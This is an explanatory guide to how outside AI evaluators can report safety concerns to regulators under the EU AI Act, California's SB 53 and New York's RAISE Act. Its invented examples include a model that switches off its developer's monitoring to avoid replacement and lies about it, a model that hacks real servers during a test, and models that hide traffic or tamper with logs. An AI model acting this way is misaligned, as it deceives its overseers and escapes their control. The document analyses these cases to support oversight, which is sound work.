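# How outside AI evaluators can report safety concerns to regulators under EU and US state law

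## Who are outside evaluators, and what might they need to tell a regulator?

Outside evaluators are people and organisations that test a company's AI models without being its employees. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of those abilities. Much of this work happens at the invitation of the developer, the company that trains the model and puts it on the market. In those cases, the developer grants access, sets the terms and decides what to do about the results.

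An evaluator who finds something alarming would normally tell the developer first. If the developer does nothing, or does something the evaluator thinks is wrong, the evaluator may want to tell a regulator. Three laws are relevant at that point: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three put their main duties on developers, and lawmakers gave little thought to evaluators as a source of reports. Whether an evaluator can use the reporting channels depends on who the evaluator is and the type of concern.

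### Four positions

Some outside organisations test AI models under contract with the developer. Examples are METR, a Californian research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, a London group known for testing whether models deceive their overseers. Their staff often get a model before release. They may also get a version with some safeguards switched off or see the model's written reasoning, and they can question the developer's engineers. In exchange, the organisation accepts confidentiality terms, and the developer may ask to review a report before publication. Terms vary between contracts and few are public, so general statements about them are somewhat uncertain. Staff normally have a contract only with the evaluation organisation, not with the developer, which makes it harder to apply rules written for the developer's own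 workforce to them.

Individual contractors deal with the developer more directly. Developers pay experts, such as virologists or computer security specialists, to try to make a model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Contractors see a test interface and the answers to their own prompts, but rarely what other testers found or how the developer weighed the findings before release. A personal confidentiality agreement usually covers the work.

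Researchers with only public access use the same chatbot or paid interface as any customer, or download the model if the developer has released it. They see the finished product with its safeguards on, plus whatever the developer publishes, so they know the least of any outside evaluators about what happened inside the company. They are also the freest to speak, because they have signed no confidentiality agreement. However, they have accepted terms of service that may forbid some kinds of testing, and the developer can close their accounts.

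Government testers work for bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements and the secrecy rules of public service bind the testers. The institute is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to change anything. In the EU, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the AI Act. These experts already work for the regulator, so they need no reporting channel.

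### The three laws

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (a "provider" in EU law), wherever it is based. The heaviest duties concern general-purpose models with systemic risk, the legal class for the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the Future of Life Institute, the duties began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Following it creates no legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies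 that adopted the Code keep to it. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office now runs a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models.

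The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and members of the public.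 The state's Attorney General receives protected disclosures from "covered employees", the developer's employees whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, and is the only one who can sue for penalties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. That rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers and members of the public will send incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law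 firm Morrison Foerster, notes that New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in California's.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who receives reports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that place such models on the EU market | AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Cal OES for incidents; Attorney General for covered employees | In application since 1 January 2026 |
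| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones, for models with a link to New York | DFS office | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Much contracted testing happens before a model is released. In both states, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run, and large developers must also assess the risks of using a model internally. But giving someone access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so an evaluator can have results for weeks while the developer still has no duty to publish a report on that model.

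*Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the EU market. The AI Office can still learn about some models before release, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. But an evaluator worried about a model that the developer has never offered in Europe has weaker grounds for a report in the EU than in California.

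### Models and systems

The EU routes depend on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. It becomes a system when someone adds the other parts people need to use it. The European Commission gives a user interface as an example. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for members of the European Parliament, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a general-purpose model. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI builds around its models, is a system. AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, are also systems and typically contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to them.

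The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities were originally responsible for enforcing most of the rules for systems, as Marcelin described in March 2026. In July, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems developed by the same company or group of companies as the underlying model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority generally still oversees that chatbot.

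The AI Office has three reporting channels, and which one an evaluator can use depends on the subject of the concern and the evaluator's connection to the provider. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, describes the channels based on the Office's documentation. The complaint tool is open to individuals and organisations generally and takes complaints about systems that the AI Office alone supervises. It excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. Only downstream providers can use the separate channel for complaints about those duties. The whistleblower tool covers both models and systems, but only people with a professional connection to the provider can use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors,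 shareholders and members of management bodies. An individual red teamer fits that list fairly easily, but an employee of METR fits it less easily because the agreement with the developer is METR's, not the employee's.

The complaint tool can cover a lesser failing but not a far more serious one. Suppose a researcher with public access finds that a developer's chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine. This is a complaint about a system, so the researcher can use the tool if the developer also made the underlying model. But if the same researcher has good reason to believe that the developer never tested the model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the tool is the wrong place to report it, because the concern is about a duty attached to the model.

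In practice, the line between model and system is unclear. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes the model, or put a filter in front of it, which changes the system. An evaluator who gets a dangerous answer through a chat window may be unable to tell which safeguard failed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a general problem and gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. When regulators accused it of violating privacy, Clearview answered that its recognition algorithm was separate from its database of facial data. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence of how the AI Office would rule, but it does show that a company can use the distinction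 as a defence.

### Four kinds of concern

An evaluator may suspect that a developer has broken the law, for example by deploying a new large model in California without publishing its risk summaries, or by skipping a required evaluation in the EU. In the EU, the evaluator can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool if they have the required professional connection. In California and New York, the public reporting channels at Cal OES and the DFS office are for critical safety incidents, which do not include a missing document. Each state's Attorney General can act on the breach, and neither statute stops an outsider from writing to that office, but neither sets up a channel for non-employees to do so.

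A developer may also depart from its own published safety framework, for instance by releasing a model that has crossed a danger threshold without the protections it had promised. Under California and New York law, this is a violation in itself if the company is a large frontier developer. A smaller developer doesn't have to write a framework, so ignoring one breaks no framework rule, though it could still break the law by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. In the EU, a company's own framework does not have the force of law, but departing from it may suggest that the company is neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risk or not following the Code of Practice. An evaluator would have to frame the report in those terms.

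Published summaries can omit or misstate evaluation results. An evaluator under contract can notice this by comparing the summary with its own findings, but a researcher with only public access will rarely know that a result existed. Both state laws forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses name only large ones. Omissions are harder to challenge than false statements because the laws require summaries and let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. An evaluator who complains that an important result is missing must therefore show that its absence misleads. The EU's fines for incorrect information apply to what a provider gives the Commission in response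 to a request, which an outsider is unlikely to see.

The last concern is a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability or behaves dangerously, which is what evaluators are there to find. An evaluator may think a model too dangerous to release even if the developer commissioned the test, read the result and followed every rule. In the EU, a panel of 60 independent scientists can warn the AI Office of a risk without alleging that anybody broke the law, but being an evaluator does not in itself give someone a seat on the panel. The two states' mechanisms for public reports are narrower. They cover critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, and must record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use of the model.

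One set of facts can support several of these concerns. For example, an evaluator under contract might find that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a pathogen. The developer's framework promises extra safeguards at that level, but the developer releases the model without them and publishes a summary that describes the results as reassuring. The evaluator's original finding was a dangerous ability, which neither state's incident channel plainly covers. After release, the evaluator may also have evidence that the developer broke its framework and made a misleading statement, both of which the Attorney General can pursue against a large developer. To report these, the evaluator would need the framework and the published summary as well as its test logs, and the report would go to a different office.

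## Does a dangerous test result count as a reportable incident?

A dangerous test result usually doesn't count, because the definitions of a reportable incident in California, New York and the EU mostly require that someone has already been harmed or that something important has already broken down. The two state laws make an exception for models that deceive their developer, but it doesn't cover deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. Small differences in the facts can decide whether a finding qualifies, so the exact wording of the definitions matters to evaluators.

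### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which contains the definitions for the RAISE Act, has the same four:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds.
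- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

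Incidents that involve model weights or loss of control count if even one person is injured. Property damage alone doesn't count unless it is large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that escapes its developer's control and wipes a company's records without injuring anybody would normally fall outside the list. SB 53's employment provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that leads to property damage. That definition only helps determine which employees are "covered employees", so it doesn't widen what people can report to Cal OES.

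Catastrophic risk has the same definition in both states, as Morrison Foerster notes. It is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

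- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The first exclusion affects how evaluators should design their tests, because showing that a model answers questions about pathogens proves little unless the evaluator also shows that people couldn't get the same help from a textbook or a web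 search.

Neither law specifies how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause before it counts as an incident. Since the definition of the risk includes the thresholds, the natural reading is that the risk materialises only when more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or when losses pass $1 billion. Arguably, an event that injured three people but might have killed hundreds also qualifies, but even this looser reading would not cover a test result that has harmed nobody.

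Deception of the developer is the only listed incident that requires no harm, so it is the one evaluators are most likely to encounter. The exclusion attached to it covers only behaviour that the evaluation aimed to elicit. If evaluators are measuring how well a model writes software and discover that it has tampered with the developer's activity logs, the exclusion doesn't apply.

Their report could still fail to meet two other conditions. The model must deceive its developer and undermine the developer's own controls or monitoring, so a model that fools outside evaluators in tests on the evaluators' computers may not qualify. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the evaluators have to connect it to possible mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. A model that hides its attempts to copy itself to another server might meet that condition, but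 one that lies about whether it checked its code probably doesn't.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. In the text discussed in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), which predates the Digital Omnibus, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these:

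- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers many more harms than the state definitions. A single death is enough, property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion, and unlawful discrimination could qualify without any physical injury. DLA Piper notes criticism that some of the terms are vague. The word "indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes between the malfunction and the harm, but harm must still occur.

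Article 55 sets out the reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The duty arises when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident", according to the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*. The mention of development suggests that harm during testing could count. This is less certain for a model that has never been on the market, because the Act has an exclusion for research and development.

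Neither the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) nor the Commission's guidance clearly extends the reporting duty to near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Code's risk management rules require a company that has signed it to consider near misses when identifying a model's risks. The company must also reassess its safety framework if near misses involving its own or similar models suggest that a systemic risk is unacceptable. These rules don't require the company to report near misses.

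The reporting commitment covers serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies have 2 to 15 days to report them, depending on severity. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the rule for critical infrastructure, which applies if a model caused a serious disruption or is reasonably suspected of doing so. A company therefore can't wait for proof of the cause, but the disruption must have occurred. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and a breach can be serious even if it injures no one.

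Companies still have some room to decide what qualifies. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance doesn't settle the question because it concerns Article 73, under which providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) specified that it does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission published a template for those reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers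 fill in fields based on the Code's reporting commitment.

### Three invented findings

Suppose it is early 2027 and all three laws apply. A large frontier developer has released a model in Europe and the United States, and an outside organisation is still testing it under contract. The three findings below are invented, though finding B resembles real events of 2026.

In finding A, the evaluators test whether the model will deceive its overseers to avoid being replaced. They give it office work and leave a message in the files saying that the developer is about to replace it. The model switches off the developer's monitoring tool and then denies doing so.

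Finding A isn't an incident under any of the definitions. The state laws exclude it, however strong the evidence is, because nobody has been harmed and the evaluators designed the test to provoke this behaviour. In the EU, the deception hasn't led to any of the four listed results. If the model later did the same thing during ordinary work at the company, the state exclusion would no longer apply, and the developer might have to report it to both states.

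In finding B, the evaluators ask the model to break into practice computers they set up for a hacking exercise. Because they made a mistake in the network settings, the model reaches the internet, breaks into the servers of two real companies and copies some files. Nobody is injured.

On those facts alone, finding B is not a critical safety incident either. The loss of control caused no death or bodily injury. The model carried out a cyberattack without oversight, which is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage is far below $1 billion. The provision on weights doesn't apply because it protects the model's own weights, not other companies' computers.

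The answer could change if the model disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring, because the evaluators could then argue that it deceived the developer. The exclusion would probably not apply, because they designed the exercise to measure hacking, not deception. They would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU definition is more likely to cover finding B. If the files contained personal data, the break-in may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If the model damaged the servers, the damage may count as serious harm to property. The Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches may also apply if the developer has signed the Code. None of this is certain, but an evaluator could reasonably argue that the developer must report the event to the AI Office.

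In finding C, the developer publishes a summary claiming that the model gives no more help with biological weapons than a web search does. But in the evaluators' trial, people without laboratory training who used the model planned the relevant work far better than those who used only a search engine.

Finding C is potentially the most serious of the three, but it describes a dangerous ability and an inaccurate document rather than an event, so no incident definition covers it. It may instead show a breach of the two states' bans on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

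| Definition | A: deception in a test built to provoke it | B: real computers reached, nobody hurt | C: safety claim contradicts the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: stolen or altered weights causing injury | No | No | No |
| California and New York: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No, the losses are far too small | No |
| California and New York: loss of control causing injury | No | No, there is no injury | No |
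| California and New York: deception of the developer | No, the evaluation exclusion applies | Only if the model also deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | No |
| EU: serious incident | No | Possibly, through a rights infringement or serious property damage | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence for the developer's own risk assessment | Near miss, and possibly a reportable cybersecurity breach | Evidence for the developer's own risk assessment |
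| Possible grounds outside incident reporting | Breach of a framework or of EU risk duties, if the developer ignores the result | The same | False or misleading statement; breach of EU risk duties |

### Should a hazard have to cause harm first?

Incident channels are mainly for harm that has already happened, but evaluators mostly find hazards before they cause harm. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature gave two reasons for incident reporting. One was to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, which fits a definition based on harm. The other was to inform authorities of emerging risks and let them respond if models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. The definition serves this second purpose less well, because a test can reveal a capability long before anyone uses it to cause harm.

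The findings don't explain the exclusion for evaluations, but there is a good case for it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios designed to provoke deception and the model deceives it in 50 of them. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to file 50 reports, while a competitor that ran no such tests would file none. That would give developers a reason to test less and keep outside evaluators away. Officials would also have to sort through many reports about artificial situations to find the few that matter.

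The states receive some information about hazards by other means. Large developers publish summaries at release, and they must also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The developer writes all of these, so if an evaluator disagrees with the developer about what a result means, the state may get only the developer's version.

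Waiting for harm also defeats much of the purpose of testing a model before release. Regulators can more easily prevent a disaster if they learn about a dangerous ability while few people have access to it. Because the information that explains an incident may be lost by the time anyone notices the harm, companies have to keep relevant records in advance under the EU Code, a point that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also makes. But companies can keep these records without telling the AI Office about the hazard.

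New York's own legislative history shows that a different definition was possible. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, used the term "safety incident". It covered known cases of critical harm, but also four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way the user had not requested
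- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of its weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model.

Finding B would probably have qualified as a safety incident under that text, because the model went beyond what the evaluators asked and the controls on its network access failed. Finding A might have qualified too, because the definition didn't exclude evaluations. Finding C still wouldn't have qualified, because it isn't an event. Under an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill (S. 6953-A), only developers had a way to report such incidents. The final law also lets members of the public report, but they can report far fewer kinds of event.

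The argument about discouraging tests is a stronger reason to exclude finding A than to exclude finding B. No one designed B's test to cause a break-in at a real company, and a developer can avoid similar reports by securing its tests instead of running fewer. A definition could include events like B and still exclude deliberately provoked behaviour, but it would need a severity threshold so that developers would not have to report every minor failure of a control.

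California has no scheduled review of this question. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". The DFS office in New York can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report from 2028, and the New York State Senate also authorised it to consider additional reporting requirements.

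### Other grounds for reporting a hazard

An evaluator can still present a hazard to a regulator as evidence that the developer has neglected a legal duty. Besides the test result, the evaluator has to show what the developer did or failed to do afterwards. For finding A, the evaluator could show that a large developer kept the model in use without the stronger monitoring it had promised in its framework for any model that deceives its overseers.

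For finding C, the dates are especially important because of the states' good-faith exception. A developer that published its summary before it saw the evaluator's data has a much better defence than one that already had it. A contradiction between two studies also doesn't by itself make the developer's statement misleading. The developer might argue that its own experts ran a better test, so the evaluator should be ready to explain why the results differ.

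In the EU, the evaluator can argue that the developer has failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. If the developer has signed the European Commission's Code, the Code gives fairly specific standards for this. Findings A and B could both require the developer to reassess its framework, A because the model may have developed a materially different tendency and B because it was a near miss. If the developer didn't do so, the evaluator could cite the missing assessment.

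For finding C, the evaluator could ask the AI Office to compare the evaluator's data with the safety report that the developer must submit before release. ALLAI says this report describes the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks. The AI Office will have the report even if the evaluator never sees it.

Companies that have signed the Code must also give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reporting this way doesn't notify a regulator, but it creates a dated record that the company knew about the problem, which could be important if the evaluator later alleges that the company ignored it.

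An evaluator in the EU who can't show a breach may still be able to turn to the scientific panel. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes both actual and reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety and security, so a dangerous ability can be evidence of a systemic risk before anyone misuses it. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, on that basis, but the evaluator would first have to persuade the panel to act.

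## Which routes into the EU AI Office are open to an evaluator?

People who have worked for a developer can probably report a concern about its models to the AI Office, anonymously if they wish. An evaluation organisation can't file a formal complaint about a model in its own name unless it also provides a product built on that model. It can complain about an AI system, but few of the dangers evaluators look for break the rules for systems.

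Organisations that test under contract can also reach the AI Office through the developer. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice attach outside evaluators' reports to the one they send the Office before a release. This can work well, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### The whistleblower tool

The European Commission opened the whistleblower tool in November 2025 for individuals "professionally connected" to a provider. Of the three tools, only this one accepts anonymous reports. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They also get a secure inbox, through which the AI Office can ask them questions without learning who they are.

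*Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), an article by Creatives Unite, a news site for the cultural sector, quotes the Commission's explanation of who counts as professionally connected, which lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) gives a broader reading, under which anyone who learned of the problem in a professional context can report it, including contractors and suppliers. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, gave the Commission limited advice on the tool's policies, so its reading deserves some weight, but it isn't official.

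An individual red teamer qualifies on either reading, as a self-employed collaborator. The Commission's list mentions former employees but not former collaborators. Excluding former collaborators would be odd, since many red-teaming contracts last only a few weeks.

Staff at an organisation such as METR are not on the Commission's list, but on AIWI's reading they qualify if their employer supplies a service to the developer. AIWI bases that reading on the EU Whistleblower Directive, which also covers people working under the direction of a company's contractors and suppliers. It may not clearly cover staff at an organisation that tests a model under an access agreement without charging, because such an organisation isn't a supplier in the usual sense, although the connection is still professional. The AI Office has little reason to turn these evaluators away, but the published wording doesn't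 guarantee that it will accept them.

Researchers with only public access probably don't qualify, because paying for a chatbot makes someone a customer. Even if a university researcher tests chatbots for a living, AIWI's reading also requires information about what happens inside the company, and a chatbot's answers reveal little about that. Read literally, the mention of shareholders would let a researcher report on Google's models after buying one share in its parent company, Alphabet. The AI Office might well reject this literal reading, since owning the share wouldn't give the researcher any inside knowledge.

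Government testers have a professional connection to the developers whose models they examine, but they don't fit any category on the list. Their secrecy rules may also forbid them from reporting as individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute would more naturally approach the AI Office as one public body to another.

According to AIWI, people outside Europe, including in California, can use the tool, although EU protection against retaliation may not cover them.

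The restriction to individuals matters more to evaluators than the details of the list. If an evaluation organisation's leadership wants to report a finding to the AI Office, the organisation can't submit it through this tool. A staff member has to submit it personally and take on the legal risk, even though a whole team produced the finding.

A dangerous test result may be enough for a report even if the evaluator can't identify a broken rule. When the tool opened, the Commission invited information on breaches of the AI Act and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it. The Commission's current page mentions "harmful practices or other violations", which suggests that a harmful practice must also be a violation, so a report that also names a legal duty is safer.

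The AI Office has committed to deadlines for its replies. Pingen reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether the case is within its powers. It should give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three designated officials receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it could not verify these safeguards in practice.

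Anonymity also depends on the evidence an evaluator submits. If a developer gave an unreleased version of a model to five outside testers, a report that quotes the model's answers narrows the possible sources to those five and the company's own staff. Test logs can identify the individual, because developers often record which account sent each prompt. An evaluator can reduce this risk by describing the result first and offering the logs later through the inbox, although the AI Office will find it harder to act on a report without evidence.

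### The complaint tool for AI systems

Individuals and organisations such as METR can use the complaint tool, which is based on Article 85 of the AI Act. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. Complainants get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. If the complainant consents, the Office may pass the complaint to a national authority.

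The tool covers the systems defined in Article 75(1), which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote as part of the Digital Omnibus. They include developers' own systems, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land lists Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among these services.

National authorities still supervise some of the developers' own systems. These include systems used in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as some that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. PPC Land points out that the tool's page lists fewer exceptions than the regulation, so complainants should rely on the regulation.

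The tool excludes the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, most complaints about a chatbot will have to concern the practices that Article 5 prohibits or the transparency duties in Article 50. A chatbot that helps someone plan a cyberattack doesn't obviously breach either article.

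One new prohibition does fit evaluators' work. From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer a system in the EU that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if two conditions hold:

- the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A system that a company intends for this purpose is illegal in any case. Evaluators who test safeguards can produce evidence for both conditions. If the same few prompts get past an image generator's filters on most attempts, and still work a month after the provider learned of them, the output is reproducible and the safeguards are probably inadequate.

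Tests that involve child sexual abuse material carry a serious legal risk. A recital to the amending regulation treats red teaming for compliance with the ban as legitimate where national law provides a defence. Evaluators need to check that their country has such a defence before testing.

The AI Office doesn't have to investigate a complaint. The new Article 75a allows it to use its powers in response to an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but sets no deadline for a decision. If a national authority sends a reasoned request about a system that the AI Office supervises, however, the Office must take "utmost account" of it and say within four months whether it will act. An organisation with strong evidence about a system may therefore do better by persuading a national authority to make a request.

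### The channel for downstream providers

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers the duties that the complaint tool leaves out. An evaluator is most likely to care about breaches of those duties, but only a downstream provider may file a complaint through this channel.

The complainant signs a form, emails it to the AI Office and explains why it is eligible to complain. Complaints cannot be anonymous. Article 89(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in *Article 89* on euaiact.com, sets the minimum content. The complaint must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and say which provisions the complainant thinks the developer has breached and why. It may also include information that the complainant gathered on its own initiative.

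If the Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint and later wants to close them without a penalty, it must first let the provider respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets this rule and gives no similar right to whistleblowers or to people who write to the AI Office informally.

The AI Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, according to Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*. To qualify, an evaluator must have developed such a system, not just tested a model, and must have placed it on the EU market or put it into service under its own name, though it doesn't have to charge for it.

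Some evaluation companies probably meet this definition. Suppose a company sells software in Europe that uses a developer's model to grade other models' answers. The software is an AI system that integrates the developer's model, so the company is a downstream provider. As worded, Article 89(2) doesn't require the breach to have affected the complainant's product, so the company could complain that the developer never tested the same model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The Commission might still expect some link between the complaint and the product.

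The argument is weaker for an evaluator that builds software around a model only to test it. Evaluators often do this, for instance by giving a model command-line access so it can attempt hacking tasks. The result may be an AI system, but running it in a closed test environment is hard to describe as putting it into service. An evaluator that released a token chatbot to gain the right to complain might literally meet the definition, but it would risk having the AI Office reject the complaint as an abuse and the developer close its account.

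An evaluator without a product could instead give its findings to a company that has one. The company could attach them to its own complaint, since the Act lets it include any information it considers relevant. But few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the accused developer can access the file to defend itself.

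There is a reasonable case for giving downstream providers a special right. The Future of Life Institute argues that these providers have the developer's technical documentation and know the model better than most people. But contracted evaluators often know its dangerous abilities even better, because they may have tested it with safeguards switched off, which ordinary business customers can't do. If knowledge of the model justifies the right, it is hard to see why evaluators shouldn't have it too.

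### What an organisation can do without a right to complain

An evaluation organisation without its own product has no formal right to complain about a model, even though such organisations have the most relevant evidence.

The organisation can still write to the AI Office. The AI Office's tasks include monitoring developers, and the Commission can request documents and use its other powers over models without waiting for a complaint. A persuasive letter can therefore lead to the same investigation as a formal complaint. The organisation can sign the letter, explain its methods and offer to repeat the test for officials. A letter signed by a respected evaluator may well be more convincing than an anonymous report from one of its staff.

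However, the AI Office has not publicly committed to answering such letters within a set time. The writer has no right to feedback, or to be heard if the Commission decides to do nothing. It helps to make the letter easy to act on, for instance by naming a specific document for the AI Office to request from the developer.

A letter can also have an effect without an investigation. Companies that have signed the European Commission's Code of Practice must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify a model's systemic risks, so they would have to consider a relevant evaluator's finding if the AI Office passed it on. The same applies to information from the scientific panel and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example, so government testers' findings could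 also reach companies this way.

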